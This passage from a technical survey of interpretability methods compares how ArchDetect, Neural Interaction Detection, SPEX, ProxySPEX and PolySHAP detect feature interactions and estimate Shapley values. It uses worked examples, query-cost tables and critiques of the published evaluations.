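| {1,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores equal the exact mean squared differences because each pair's derivative depends on at most one other feature, and the two contexts cover both states of that feature. ArchDetect squares before averaging, so it also gives each pair in the three-way majority vote a score of 1, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair zero.

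### Why two contexts might be enough

ArchDetect finds different kinds of interaction in the two contexts. When all the other features are present, it finds features that have an effect only in combination. Tsang and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognises a cat only if the image contains an ear, a nose and fur. The ear and nose have a joint effect only when the fur is visible.

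Masking all the other features lets ArchDetect find features that can replace each other. Suppose any one of four negative words is enough to make a review negative. Removing "bad" and "awful" from the full sentence changes nothing because "terrible" and "horrible" remain. In the blank sentence, adding either "bad" or "awful" has the full effect, and adding the other has no further effect. The discrete derivative is therefore 0 in the full context and has a magnitude of 1 in the empty one.

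An interaction can also depend on some features having their actual values while others have their baseline values. ArchDetect excludes most of these cases by assuming that actual and baseline values never jointly create an interaction among more than three features. Tsang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for text because a blank token has no meaning. For example, a model is unlikely to respond specially to "bad", "terrible" and "horrible" combined with a blank in place of "awful".

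The limit is three because ArchDetect can always detect a single mixed interaction of that size with its two contexts. In a game, the factor $(1-x_i)$ means that feature $i$ has to be masked. For example, $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ is 1 only if features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is masked. Each pair leaves only one feature as its context, and ArchDetect tests both states of that feature, so all three pairs score 0.5.

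With four features, this can fail. For $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$, the pair {1,3} has a non-zero derivative only if feature 2 is unmasked and feature 4 is masked. ArchDetect never tests that combination, so it gives the pair a score of zero. It detects {1,2} in the empty context and {3,4} in the full one, but it detects no pair with one feature from each.

Under the assumption, every interaction affects each of its pairs in at least one of the two contexts, although several interactions can cancel each other out in that context. Whether the assumption holds depends on the model and on how neutral the baseline is. In the published reviews of Tsang and colleagues' paper, one reviewer doubted that a truly uninformative baseline is easy to find for deep networks. The reviewer gave as a counterexample a function that responds only when exactly five of ten features are on.

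### How the score treats large interactions

ArchDetect matches the mean squared difference on the running example, but the two measures differ for larger interactions. The table gives the scores of one pair inside a single product of $n$ features with a coefficient of 1.

| Features in the product | Mean squared difference | ArchDetect score | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
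| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.000004 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

In a product of 20 features, any two interact only when the other 18 are present. This happens in one of 262,144 contexts, so the pair's mean squared difference is almost zero. ArchDetect always includes that context and gives it half the weight. It therefore overestimates the mean squared difference for interactions among many features, but it also finds interactions that a random sample of contexts would almost certainly miss.

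ArchDetect can rank pairs poorly for choosing pairwise terms. Suppose a game contains the term $0.6x_1x_2$ and a product of 20 other features with a coefficient of 1. ArchDetect gives the pair {1,2} a score of 0.36 and every pair inside the large product a score of 0.5, so all 190 of those pairs rank above {1,2}. The Shapley interaction index ranks {1,2} first, giving it 0.6 and each of the 190 pairs 0.05. A regression limited to a few pairwise terms would probably gain more from {1,2}.

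### The number of queries

Testing each pair separately would take eight queries, or 14,160 for the 1,770 pairs of 60 features. ArchDetect needs far fewer because the pairs share most of their coalitions. In the empty context, it needs the coalitions with no features, one feature or two features:

$$1+d+\frac{d(d-1)}{2}.$$

In the full context, it needs the same number of coalitions, this time with no features, one feature or two features missing. With five or more features, the two groups don't overlap, so the total is

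$$d^2+d+2.$$

With four features, a coalition with two features present also has two missing, so the same six coalitions appear in both the pair-present and pair-missing groups. Counting each of them once reduces the total from 22 to 16, which is every coalition in the game.

| Features | Pairs | ArchDetect queries | Share of a 20,000-query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91 | 212 | 1% |
| 60 | 1,770 | 3,662 | 18% |
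| 101 | 5,050 | 10,304 | 52% |
| 256 | 32,640 | 65,794 | 329% |

With 20,000 queries, ArchDetect can score at most 140 features, which would leave almost no queries for the Shapley values. With 60 features, 16,338 queries remain. A 256-word review is too long for ArchDetect, which would need four times the largest query budget that Butler and colleagues allow for that length.

Scoring every pair of pixels in a 224 by 224 image would take about 2.5 billion queries, so Tsang and colleagues first divide each image into regions of similar pixels, called superpixels, and treat each region as one feature. ArchDetect then finds interactions between regions, and the result depends partly on where the borders between them fall.

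### Merging pairs into groups

ArchDetect scores only pairs, but it can return larger groups. It starts with each feature in its own group. For every detected pair, it merges the groups that contain the two features, so each feature ends up in exactly one group.

The merging works because every subset of an interacting set also interacts, so if five features interact, all ten of their pairs do too. If ArchDetect detects those pairs, merging puts the five features in the same group. Tsang and colleagues show that after all overlapping interactions are merged, the model's output is a constant plus a separate function of each group.

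In the running example, merging puts all four features in a single group, although no interaction in the game involves all four. The pair {3,4} joins features 3 and 4, {1,2} joins features 1 and 2, and {1,3} then connects the two groups. The true interactions, {1,2,3} and {3,4}, are merged only because both contain feature 3.

Merging also discards information about interaction order. The games $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ both produce the group {1,2,3}, although the first has no three-way interaction. This is acceptable for a display that colours groups of words, but less useful for choosing regression terms. The merged group of four features in the running example has 11 subsets with at least two members, and only two have a non-zero Möbius coefficient. The individual pair scores are more informative here than the merged groups.

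A reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues pointed out that realistic models will probably give every pair a non-zero score, and merging all of those pairs would put every feature in one group. Tsang and colleagues therefore merge only the highest-scoring pairs, using the top three for text and the top five for images.

The groups can change sharply with the number of pairs kept. In the running example, keeping one pair gives the groups {3,4}, {1} and {2}. With two pairs, the result depends on how the algorithm breaks the tie among the three pairs that score 4.5. If it picks {1,2}, the groups are {3,4} and {1,2}, but if it picks {1,3}, they are {1,3,4} and {2}. With three pairs, all four features merge into one group however it breaks the tie.

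Tsang and colleagues propose a slider that lets the user vary the number of selected pairs without rerunning detection. They illustrate it with a review that calls a film predictable but praises its style. With no pairs selected, the words "predictable" and "but" count as negative. As the user adds pairs, these words join the phrase about style, and the combined group counts as positive. The slider helps a person explore one prediction, but an automatic method still needs a rule for how many pairs to include.

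### The 2020 test on synthetic functions

To test ArchDetect against known interactions, Tsang and colleagues wrote four functions of 40 features. Every feature has an actual value of 1 and a baseline value of −1. Three of the functions use conjunctions, which return 1 if all the features in a list have the required values and −1 otherwise. Each function also includes the sum of all 40 features.

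| Function | Interactions | Interacting pairs, out of 780 |
|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | Products of two features: all pairs among features 1–10, and each of 11–20 with each of 21–30 | 145 |
| $F_2$ | Features 1–20 all at actual values; features 11–30 all at actual values | 335 |
| $F_3$ | Features 1–20 all at baseline values; features 11–30 all at actual values | 335 |
| $F_4$ | Features 1 and 2 at actual values with 3 at baseline; features 11–30 all at actual values | 193 |

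AUC measured how well each method ranked the pairs. It is the probability that a random interacting pair scores higher than a random non-interacting one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One of the rival methods, Neural Interaction Detection, trains a neural network and detects interactions from its weights. Integrated Hessians could not run on the conjunctions.

| Function | ArchDetect | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Analysis of variance | Neural Interaction Detection | Integrated Hessians |
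|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| $F_2$ | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 | – |
| $F_3$ | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.54 | – |
| $F_4$ | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | – |

Tsang and colleagues built these functions for the contexts that ArchDetect inspects, so the win is less decisive than it looks. A conjunction of 20 actual values affects a pair of its features only if the other 18 also have their actual values, as they do in the full context. If the conjunction is of baseline values, the other 18 must be masked, as they are in the empty context. The one mixed interaction, in $F_4$, has three features, the largest size that the assumption allows. None of the four functions violates it, so we can't tell from this test what happens when the assumption fails.

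The low scores of the Shapley interaction index probably come from how Tsang and colleagues estimated it. For a pair in one of the 20-feature conjunctions, the discrete derivative is 2 when the other 18 features have the required values and 0 otherwise. The exact index is therefore

$$\frac{2}{20-2+1}=\frac{2}{19}\approx 0.105.$$

Pairs that belong to both conjunctions have an index of 4/19, and non-interacting pairs have one of zero. Ranking the pairs by the size of the exact index would give an AUC of 1.0 on all four functions, including the three where the reported AUCs are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51.

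Tsang and colleagues do not say how they estimated the index or how many contexts they sampled. The reported values match those expected if each context included each of the other features with probability 1/2. Such a context has a 1 in 262,144 chance of revealing a given pair in a 20-feature conjunction, so the ranking of those pairs would be random. In $F_4$, the estimator would still find the three pairs of the small conjunction, giving an expected AUC of $(3+190\times0.5)/193=0.51$, the same as the reported value. With proper Shapley weights, the chance per context rises to 1 in 19, and 20 contexts per pair would reveal about two thirds of the pairs.

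Sampling could also explain the Shapley-Taylor index's AUC of 0.78 on $F_3$. The index gives more weight to contexts with few features present, which reveal the conjunction of baseline values. Sampling 20 contexts per pair with Shapley-Taylor weights would give expected AUCs of about 0.56, 0.77 and 0.56 on the last three functions, close to the reported 0.55, 0.78 and 0.55. In a June 2020 preprint, Tsang and colleagues reported 0.50, 0.53 and 0.51 for the same index and functions. The exact index can't have changed between the two versions, so the difference must come from the estimates or the scoring.

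The test is therefore better evidence about sampling than about the indices. Computing the exact index by evaluating every coalition would take about 1.1 trillion queries for 40 features, while ArchDetect needs 1,642. Its advantage is finding large interactions with few queries when they appear in one of its two contexts.

### Stability on BERT and ResNet152

Tsang and colleagues also tested whether more contexts would change the results on real models. They ran BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, on the test sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and ResNet152, an image classifier, on 100 random test images from ImageNet.

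They added contexts one at a time and averaged the squared differences over all contexts so far. After each addition, they compared the top five or top ten pairs with the previous list. One sequence started with ArchDetect's two contexts and continued with random ones, while the other used only random contexts.

In the sequence that began with ArchDetect's contexts, the lists of highly ranked pairs before and after adding the second context had very little overlap. The full and empty contexts therefore rank different pairs highly, which is a good reason to use both. The overlap jumped when a third context was added and then quickly levelled off. Tsang and colleagues take this as support for their assumption and for stopping at two contexts.

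The support is fairly weak, because the overlap would rise even if every new context contained new information. The third context makes up only a third of the average and the tenth only a tenth, so each new context can change the list less than the one before. Comparing each list with one from several hundred contexts would have been a stronger test.

Random contexts are also unlikely to reveal large mixed interactions. If an interaction depends on a particular combination of actual and baseline values in ten features, a random context has a 1 in 256 chance of revealing the interaction between a given pair of them. The experiment used at most about ten contexts, so it could detect violations of the assumption that involve four or five features, but would usually miss larger ones.

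No one knows the true interactions in BERT or ResNet152, so this experiment measures stability rather than accuracy. Other examples from Tsang and colleagues are plausible but also can't be checked against known interactions. In a review that calls a film lousy and unwatchable, ArchDetect found an interaction between pieces of those two words, which are several words apart. In an advertising model, it found one between the user's device and the banner's position, with no labels to check the result against. The paper compares its explanations of text and images with human labels, but this evaluates ArchAttribute's scores, not ArchDetect's choice of pairs.

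## Finding interactions by fitting a second model

ArchDetect tests every pair of features, so the number of queries grows with the square of the number of features, and it never scores a triple directly. The alternative is to run the black-box model on a sample of coalitions, fit a second model to the outputs, and look for interactions in this proxy model. The proxy can be a neural network, a sum of parity functions or a set of decision trees. Its internals can be inspected, unlike those of the black box.

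### Reading interactions from a network's weights

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) presents Neural Interaction Detection, which finds interactions from the weights of a trained neural network. The network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden units, so two features can interact only if both feed into the same hidden unit somewhere in the network. Otherwise, the network just adds their effects. To save time, the method checks only the hidden units in the first layer, where each feature has its own weight.

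Let $w_{ri}$ be the weight from feature $i$ to first-layer unit $r$, and let $z_r$ be the unit's influence on the output. The interaction strength of a set $I$ is

$$\omega(I)=\sum_r z_r\,\min_{i\in I}|w_{ri}|.$$

The influence $z_r$ comes from multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding the products. It is an upper limit on how much the output can change when the unit's value changes by 1.

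The minimum makes the score zero if any feature in the set has no connection to the unit. Tsang, Cheng and Liu tried six kinds of average, and the minimum ranked more true interactions above the first false one than any other average did. They also approximated a single ReLU unit with two inputs by a quadratic function. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of the two input weights, so the smaller weight is a good proxy for the interaction's strength.

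Suppose a network has two first-layer units. Unit A has weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 on features 1, 2 and 3, and an influence of 2. Unit B has weights of 0, 1 and 4, and an influence of 1.

- {1,2} scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4
- {2,3} scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2
- {1,3} scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1

For larger sets, the method sorts the features by weight at each unit and considers only the top two, the top three, and so on. With 60 features and 256 units, this gives at most 15,104 candidates, out of about $10^{18}$ possible sets.

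Tsang, Cheng and Liu tested the pairwise scores on ten synthetic functions of ten features, with 30,000 data points each. The average AUC was 0.92. Additive Groves, a slower method based on regression trees, reached 0.87, the H-statistic 0.76 and analysis of variance 0.72.

The scores depend on how the network learned the function. One version of the method adds a small separate network for each feature, so that the main network doesn't have to represent single-feature effects. This helped on some functions, but on one it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. The separate networks had learned a three-way interaction as three unrelated curves, which left little of it in the weights the method inspects.

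Absolute values can also produce interactions that the network doesn't have. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ equals $x_1+x_2$, which is additive, but the method scores each unit separately and gives the pair a strength of 2. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation seems more likely, and it would also inflate the score. They also report that the method often identifies three linked pairs, as in $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$, as a single three-way interaction.

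### From a dataset to one prediction

The 2017 method detects interactions across a whole dataset. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied it to single predictions in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, a separate paper from the one that introduced ArchDetect. They mask random features of one input, record the black box's output each time, and train a small network to predict the output from the mask pattern. Each explanation uses 5,000 mask patterns for training and another 1,000 for validation and testing. Neural Interaction Detection then uses the small network's weights to rank the interactions. To detect only pairs, they instead use the squared second derivative of a smooth network.

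Masking features at random also helps with correlated data, a common cause of false detections. Two words may nearly always occur together in film reviews, but the sampler can hide one without the other. The masks are still somewhat correlated because the sampler, borrowed from the explanation method LIME, first draws how many features to hide. If one feature is visible, the sampler probably hid few features, so the others are more likely to be visible too. The correlation between the masks of any two features is about 1/3.

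To decide how many interactions to keep, the method adds them one at a time to a linear model until the model's predictions stop improving. Tsang and colleagues measured the benefit of adding interactions on 40 random test inputs for each of four black-box models. The table shows the mean squared error on coalitions not used to fit the linear model.

| Black box | Single features only | With the top interaction | With all selected interactions |
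|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| ResNet152, images | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| DNA-binding classifier | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Graph network | 7,100 | 5,700 | 2,000 |

For the sentiment classifier, the selected interactions removed 95% of the error. The table doesn't show how much of this reduction came from choosing the right interactions. Measuring that would require a comparison with random groups of the same sizes.

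The method also found the same interactions in different inputs. It detected an interaction between "never" and "fails" in 36 of 40 reviews containing both words, and between "not" and "good" in 27 of 40. In the DNA classifier, it found the interaction among the letters of CACGTG, a known binding sequence, in 97.3% of 187 occurrences. For an advertising model, Tsang and colleagues ran the detector on 1,000 records and counted how often each interaction appeared. The user's internet address and the hour of day interacted in 525 of them, where a count above 71 would be unlikely by chance. A list of frequent interactions could supply the terms for many explanations, so detection would be needed only once.

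### SPEX: decoding a sparse set of coefficients

SPEX uses a sum of parity functions as its proxy and aims to find the few large Fourier coefficients of the game without listing every candidate. With few features, an ordinary regression can include every candidate term and use a penalty to set most coefficients to zero. This is impossible for a text of 1,000 words, which has about 166 million triples. SPEX therefore chooses its coalitions so that it can identify the large terms from the outputs.

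1. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** SPEX draws eight random coalitions and combines them in all 256 ways, showing a feature if an odd number of the chosen coalitions contain it. It runs the model on the 256 results and takes their Fourier transform. This gives 256 numbers, or bins, each of which is the sum of many of the game's Fourier coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.

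2. **Identify the set in each bin.** SPEX repeats the 256 queries with some features flipped, so that masked features are shown and shown features are masked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose a bin contains only the coefficient of {3,4} from the running example, which is 1.25. Flipping feature 3 changes the bin to −1.25, flipping feature 1 leaves it at 1.25, and flipping features 3 and 4 together also leaves it at 1.25.

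3. **Remove what is known and repeat.** SPEX sorts the coefficients in three different ways, each with its own random coalitions. Once it has identified a coefficient in one bin, it subtracts it from the matching bins in the other two sortings. A bin that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which SPEX can identify in the next round.

Flipping one feature at a time would take 1,000 rounds of queries for 1,000 features. SPEX needs about 50, because it takes the groups of features to flip from a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. The small coefficients in a bin act as noise and can reverse some of the signs, and the code can correct a few such errors. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the basic decoder succeeds if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but it can recover a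 five-way interaction only if all the signs are right. A refined decoder also uses the size of each value to judge which signs are doubtful.

SPEX needs about $3\cdot 2^8\cdot 5\log_2 d$ queries for $d$ features, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features. ArchDetect would need about a million for 1,000 features, but it needs fewer queries than SPEX below about 170 features.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about longer texts. They measured faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output that the proxy explains on random coalitions that were not used to fit it. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the proxy does no better than always predicting the average. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features individually. On short inputs, it was about as faithful as the best methods that list every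 interaction.

In the HotpotQA dataset, annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. For one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX's top interactions matched the marked sentences better than Faith-Shap's did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are only a flat list, so it is unclear how well they can validate interactions. A pair of marked sentences counts as fully correct whether or not the model combines them. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets.

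SPEX depends on sparsity. If many coefficients have similar sizes, most bins contain several of them and the decoder can't separate them clearly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail in this case, and that it may need too many queries for slow or expensive models.

FourierSHAP, by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, also approximates the game with a sparse set of Fourier coefficients, but uses them to calculate Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 estimators on eight games, using about 100 queries per feature, and FourierSHAP had the worst average rank. On one game with 60 features, its mean squared error was 0.0085, compared with 0.000025 for LeverageSHAP, a regression that uses only single features.

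*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a bound on the error in the Shapley values that depends on how much of the function the Fourier form leaves out. A close enough fit therefore gives accurate Shapley values, which suggests that FourierSHAP's fit was poor at this budget. A sparse Fourier form can be hard to find from a few thousand queries even if it describes the game well.

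### ProxySPEX: reading the coefficients from trees

ProxySPEX still uses Fourier coefficients but finds them with decision trees. It queries the model on coalitions drawn uniformly at random, so each feature has an even chance of being masked. It then fits gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. An algorithm from Gorji and colleagues computes the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly from their structure.

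The algorithm works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has only one coefficient, its own value, which belongs to the empty set. At a split on feature $i$, let $L(S)$ and $R(S)$ be the coefficients of the branches where the feature is masked and shown. The coefficients of the combined tree are

$$F(S)=\frac{L(S)+R(S)}{2},\qquad F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{L(S)-R(S)}{2}.$$

The term $5x_3x_4$ in the running example can be written as a tree that splits on feature 3 and then, if feature 3 is shown, on feature 4. The lower split has leaves of 0 and 5, so its Fourier coefficients are 2.5 for the empty set and −2.5 for {4}. Combining these with the other branch, which is 0, gives 1.25 for the empty set, −1.25 for {3}, −1.25 for {4} and 1.25 for {3,4}. The last value is also the pair's Fourier coefficient in the full game.

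A tree of depth 3 tests at most three features on any path, so it can't contain a four-way interaction. Butler and colleagues choose between depths of 3, 5 and unlimited by cross-validation, which tests each option on data held back from the fitting. After adding up the trees, they keep only the largest coefficients, and about 200 are enough to preserve the faithfulness of the full set. They can then refit these coefficients to the original outputs, if that lowers the cross-validation error.

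Trees grow greedily, one split at a time, and each split has to reduce the error by itself. This works well for a function such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, where the first split lets the second reduce the error further. Trees have trouble with a pure parity function of five features, because splitting on fewer than all five doesn't reduce the error. In a simulation by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did better than random forests and neural networks on functions that also contained all the smaller interactions, but did poorly on ten random five-way parities without them. SPEX doesn't rely on the smaller interactions, because it identifies each interacting set directly.

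### Are the interactions hierarchical?

ProxySPEX therefore relies on heredity, the assumption that strong interactions come with strong effects among their subsets. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They ran SPEX with enough queries to reach a faithfulness above 0.9, then listed the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients. For each set on the list, they calculated what share of the subsets formed by removing one feature were also on the list. The average share, which they call the direct subset rate, was above 80% for every $k$ they tried. SPEX was a sensible choice for this test because it doesn't favour hierarchical interactions.

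The 80% average is inflated because it includes sets that pass almost automatically. The empty set scores 100% by definition, and so does every single feature if the empty set is on the list. In the three-way majority vote, only the empty set, the three single features and the triple have non-zero Fourier coefficients. The pairs are missing, so the triple scores 0% and the other four sets score 100%, for an average of 80%. A game with no hierarchy above single features can therefore almost match the reported figure. Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list. Scores on this measure fell somewhat as the list grew but remained high. It also includes the single features, so an average over only the sets with two or more features would be more convincing.

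The finding is also specific to the Fourier form. A product of five features has one non-zero Möbius coefficient but 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset. Its direct subset rate is 100%, although no smaller group of features has any effect when the others are masked. The trees need a hierarchy of Fourier coefficients, but this hierarchy doesn't show that smaller groups of words have effects of their own.

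Both tasks used fairly small encoder models, DistilBERT for sentiment and CLIP for images with captions. Neither model generates text, so the evidence that interactions in large language models are hierarchical is indirect and comes mainly from how well ProxySPEX performs on those larger models.

### Faithfulness and the number of model calls

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and the lasso, a linear regression that scores single features and sets the scores of unimportant ones to zero. They chose the lasso over SHAP because Kang and colleagues had found SHAP much less faithful, with faithfulness values below zero. Each method received $\alpha\,d\log_2 d$ coalitions for an input with $d$ features, with $\alpha$ set to 2, 4, 6 or 8.

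| Dataset | Inputs | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama 3 family |
| DROP, questions about a paragraph | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama 3 family |
| MS-COCO, images with captions | 50 | 60–85 patches and words | CLIP |

On 1,000 new coalitions per input, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, averaged over the datasets. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of queries grew but the lasso stopped, as we would expect if the lasso's remaining error came from interactions. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the larger query budgets.

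ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Butler and colleagues illustrate this ratio with the two smaller models, DistilBERT on film reviews and CLIP on captioned images. ProxySPEX was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a slower black box, the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

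These results measure how well the proxy predicts the model's output when about half the features are masked. For a 256-word review, nearly all uniformly drawn coalitions mask between 104 and 152 words. A proxy can be very faithful on these and still be wrong about the full review with two words removed. Butler and colleagues ran one test closer to this case. They used each method to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, and removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing those of single-feature methods.

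Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to features that are not inputs. In one experiment, the features were 96 attention heads, components of a language model that combine information from different words. They switched off random groups of heads 5,000 times and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. They then used the proxies fitted by ProxySPEX and the lasso to choose which heads to keep. The models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate on new questions. Each measurement took 1.7 seconds, and all 5,000 took about two and a half hours, so a tenfold reduction in measurements can save hours.

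### Proxies compared with pair-by-pair testing

Unlike ArchDetect, a proxy can use any number of coalitions. The table applies the published settings to three input sizes.

| Method | 60 features | 256 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 3,662 | 65,794 | 1,001,002 |
| Neural Interaction Detection on masked inputs | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| SPEX | about 22,700 | about 30,700 | about 38,300 |
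| ProxySPEX, $\alpha$ = 2 to 8 | 709–2,835 | 4,096–16,384 | 19,932–79,726 |

These query counts aren't directly comparable, because ArchDetect's queries guarantee every pair a score, while 6,000 coalitions may be far too few to train a network on 1,000 features. The inputs in Tsang and colleagues' 2020 tests had an average of 18 to 112 features, depending on the black box. ProxySPEX's tenfold advantage over SPEX was also measured on smaller inputs, with at most 512 features. At 1,000 features and the highest multiplier, ProxySPEX would use twice as many queries as SPEX does with its usual settings.

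Besides the budget, a proxy has two advantages over ArchDetect. It can find a triple directly, whereas ArchDetect has to build one by merging pairs. It also learns from many contexts, including the mixed ones that ArchDetect never tests. One in 16 random coalitions has the combination that $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$ requires, so even a sample that is small for training a proxy would contain hundreds of examples.

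ArchDetect is better than a proxy model at detecting very large interactions because it always tests the full input. If a model responds only when 20 particular words are all present, 16,384 uniformly drawn coalitions have a 1.6% chance of including one that triggers the response, and without such a coalition the proxy cannot learn the interaction.

This weakness comes more from the sampling than from the proxy. If the sampler draws the coalition's size first, as LIME does, one coalition in 21 contains all 20 words, which gives about 780 such examples in the same 16,384 queries. However, this sampling correlates the features, which makes their effects harder to tell apart. Sampling coalitions uniformly avoids this correlation and makes the parity functions orthogonal, which suits a Fourier fit.

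Fumagalli and colleagues note that if a proxy can't represent the game exactly, Shapley values read directly from the proxy can stay wrong however many queries are used. This error matters less if the proxy only chooses the terms. Their estimator OddSHAP, for example, takes its list of interactions from ProxySPEX and then estimates the coefficients in a separate regression.

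## Estimating Shapley values by regression with interaction terms

OddSHAP's final regression belongs to a family of methods that began with KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. These methods treat each queried coalition as an observation and fit a simple game to the model's outputs. KernelSHAP's game has only single-feature terms. PolySHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in January 2026, adds interaction terms.

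### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP samples $m$ coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$, runs the model on each, and looks for the additive game that comes closest to the outputs. The contributions in that game are its estimates of the Shapley values. To keep the formulas short, assume that $\nu(\emptyset)=0$, which only requires subtracting the baseline output from every value. The estimates then minimise

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\frac{\mu(S_\ell)}{p(S_\ell)}\Big(\nu(S_\ell)-\sum_{i\in S_\ell}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i=\nu(D),\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{d-2}{|S|-1}}.$$

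Here $p(S)$ is the probability of sampling $S$. The weights $\mu$ match those of Faith-Shap up to a constant factor. They are largest for coalitions with only one feature shown or only one masked, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see.

Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that if the sum runs over every coalition, the best additive game under these weights has exactly the Shapley values as its contributions. KernelSHAP solves the same problem on a sample, so its error comes entirely from the coalitions it hasn't queried.

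Lundberg and Lee sampled coalitions in proportion to $\mu$, which makes the fraction $\mu/p$ constant and the regression unweighted. LeverageSHAP instead picks a coalition size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. Fumagalli and colleagues use this second scheme in their experiments. If a size has fewer coalitions than the expected number of draws, they query every coalition of that size. For example, with 20,000 queries and 60 features, each size gets about 340 queries, which is enough to query all 60 coalitions with one feature.

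Suppose KernelSHAP samples five coalitions of the running example, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {3,4}, with equal weight. Their outputs are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 6. The four single-feature outputs add up to 4, but the contributions have to add up to 12. An additive game has no interaction terms, so the fit has to spread the remaining 8 over the single features. The fitted contributions are 3.75, 2.75, 2.25 and 3.25, while the true Shapley values are 3, 2, 3.5 and 3.5.

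### PolySHAP adds a column for each interaction

PolySHAP takes a list of interaction terms, the interaction frontier $\mathcal I$, and adds one column to the regression for each. The column for a set $T$ contains 1 for coalitions that include all of $T$ and 0 for the others. With $d'=d+|\mathcal I|$ coefficients $c_T$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\frac{\mu(S_\ell)}{p(S_\ell)}\Big(\nu(S_\ell)-\sum_{T\in D\cup\mathcal I,\;T\subseteq S_\ell}c_T\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{T\in D\cup\mathcal I}c_T=\nu(D),$$

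where $D\cup\mathcal I$ means the single features together with the chosen interactions. The fitted polynomial is itself a game, and its coefficients are its Möbius coefficients. PolySHAP therefore shares each one equally among its features:

$$\phi_i=c_i+\sum_{T\in\mathcal I,\;i\in T}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

If the frontier is empty, this regression is KernelSHAP. If the frontier contains every set of up to $k$ features, the coefficients are the Faith-Shap scores of order $k$.

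With terms for the running example's two true interactions, {3,4} and {1,2,3}, the regression recovers all four Shapley values exactly from the same five coalitions. The single-feature coalitions set the first four coefficients to 2, 1, 0 and 1. The coalition {3,4} has an output of 6, so the pair's coefficient is 5. The constraint requires the coefficients to sum to 12, so the triple's coefficient is 3. Splitting each interaction's coefficient equally among its features gives feature 3 a Shapley value of $0+5/2+3/3=3.5$.

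| Terms added | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ | $\phi_4$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (KernelSHAP) | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.69 |
| {3,4} | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.13 |
| {3,4} and {1,2,3} | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| {1,4} | 4.33 | 1 | 1.67 | 5 | 2.10 |

The last row shows how much a badly chosen interaction term can harm the estimates. Features 1 and 4 don't interact, and none of the five coalitions contains both, so only the constraint determines the pair's coefficient. The regression sets it to 4.67, and sharing this between the two features makes the estimates three times worse than with no interaction terms.

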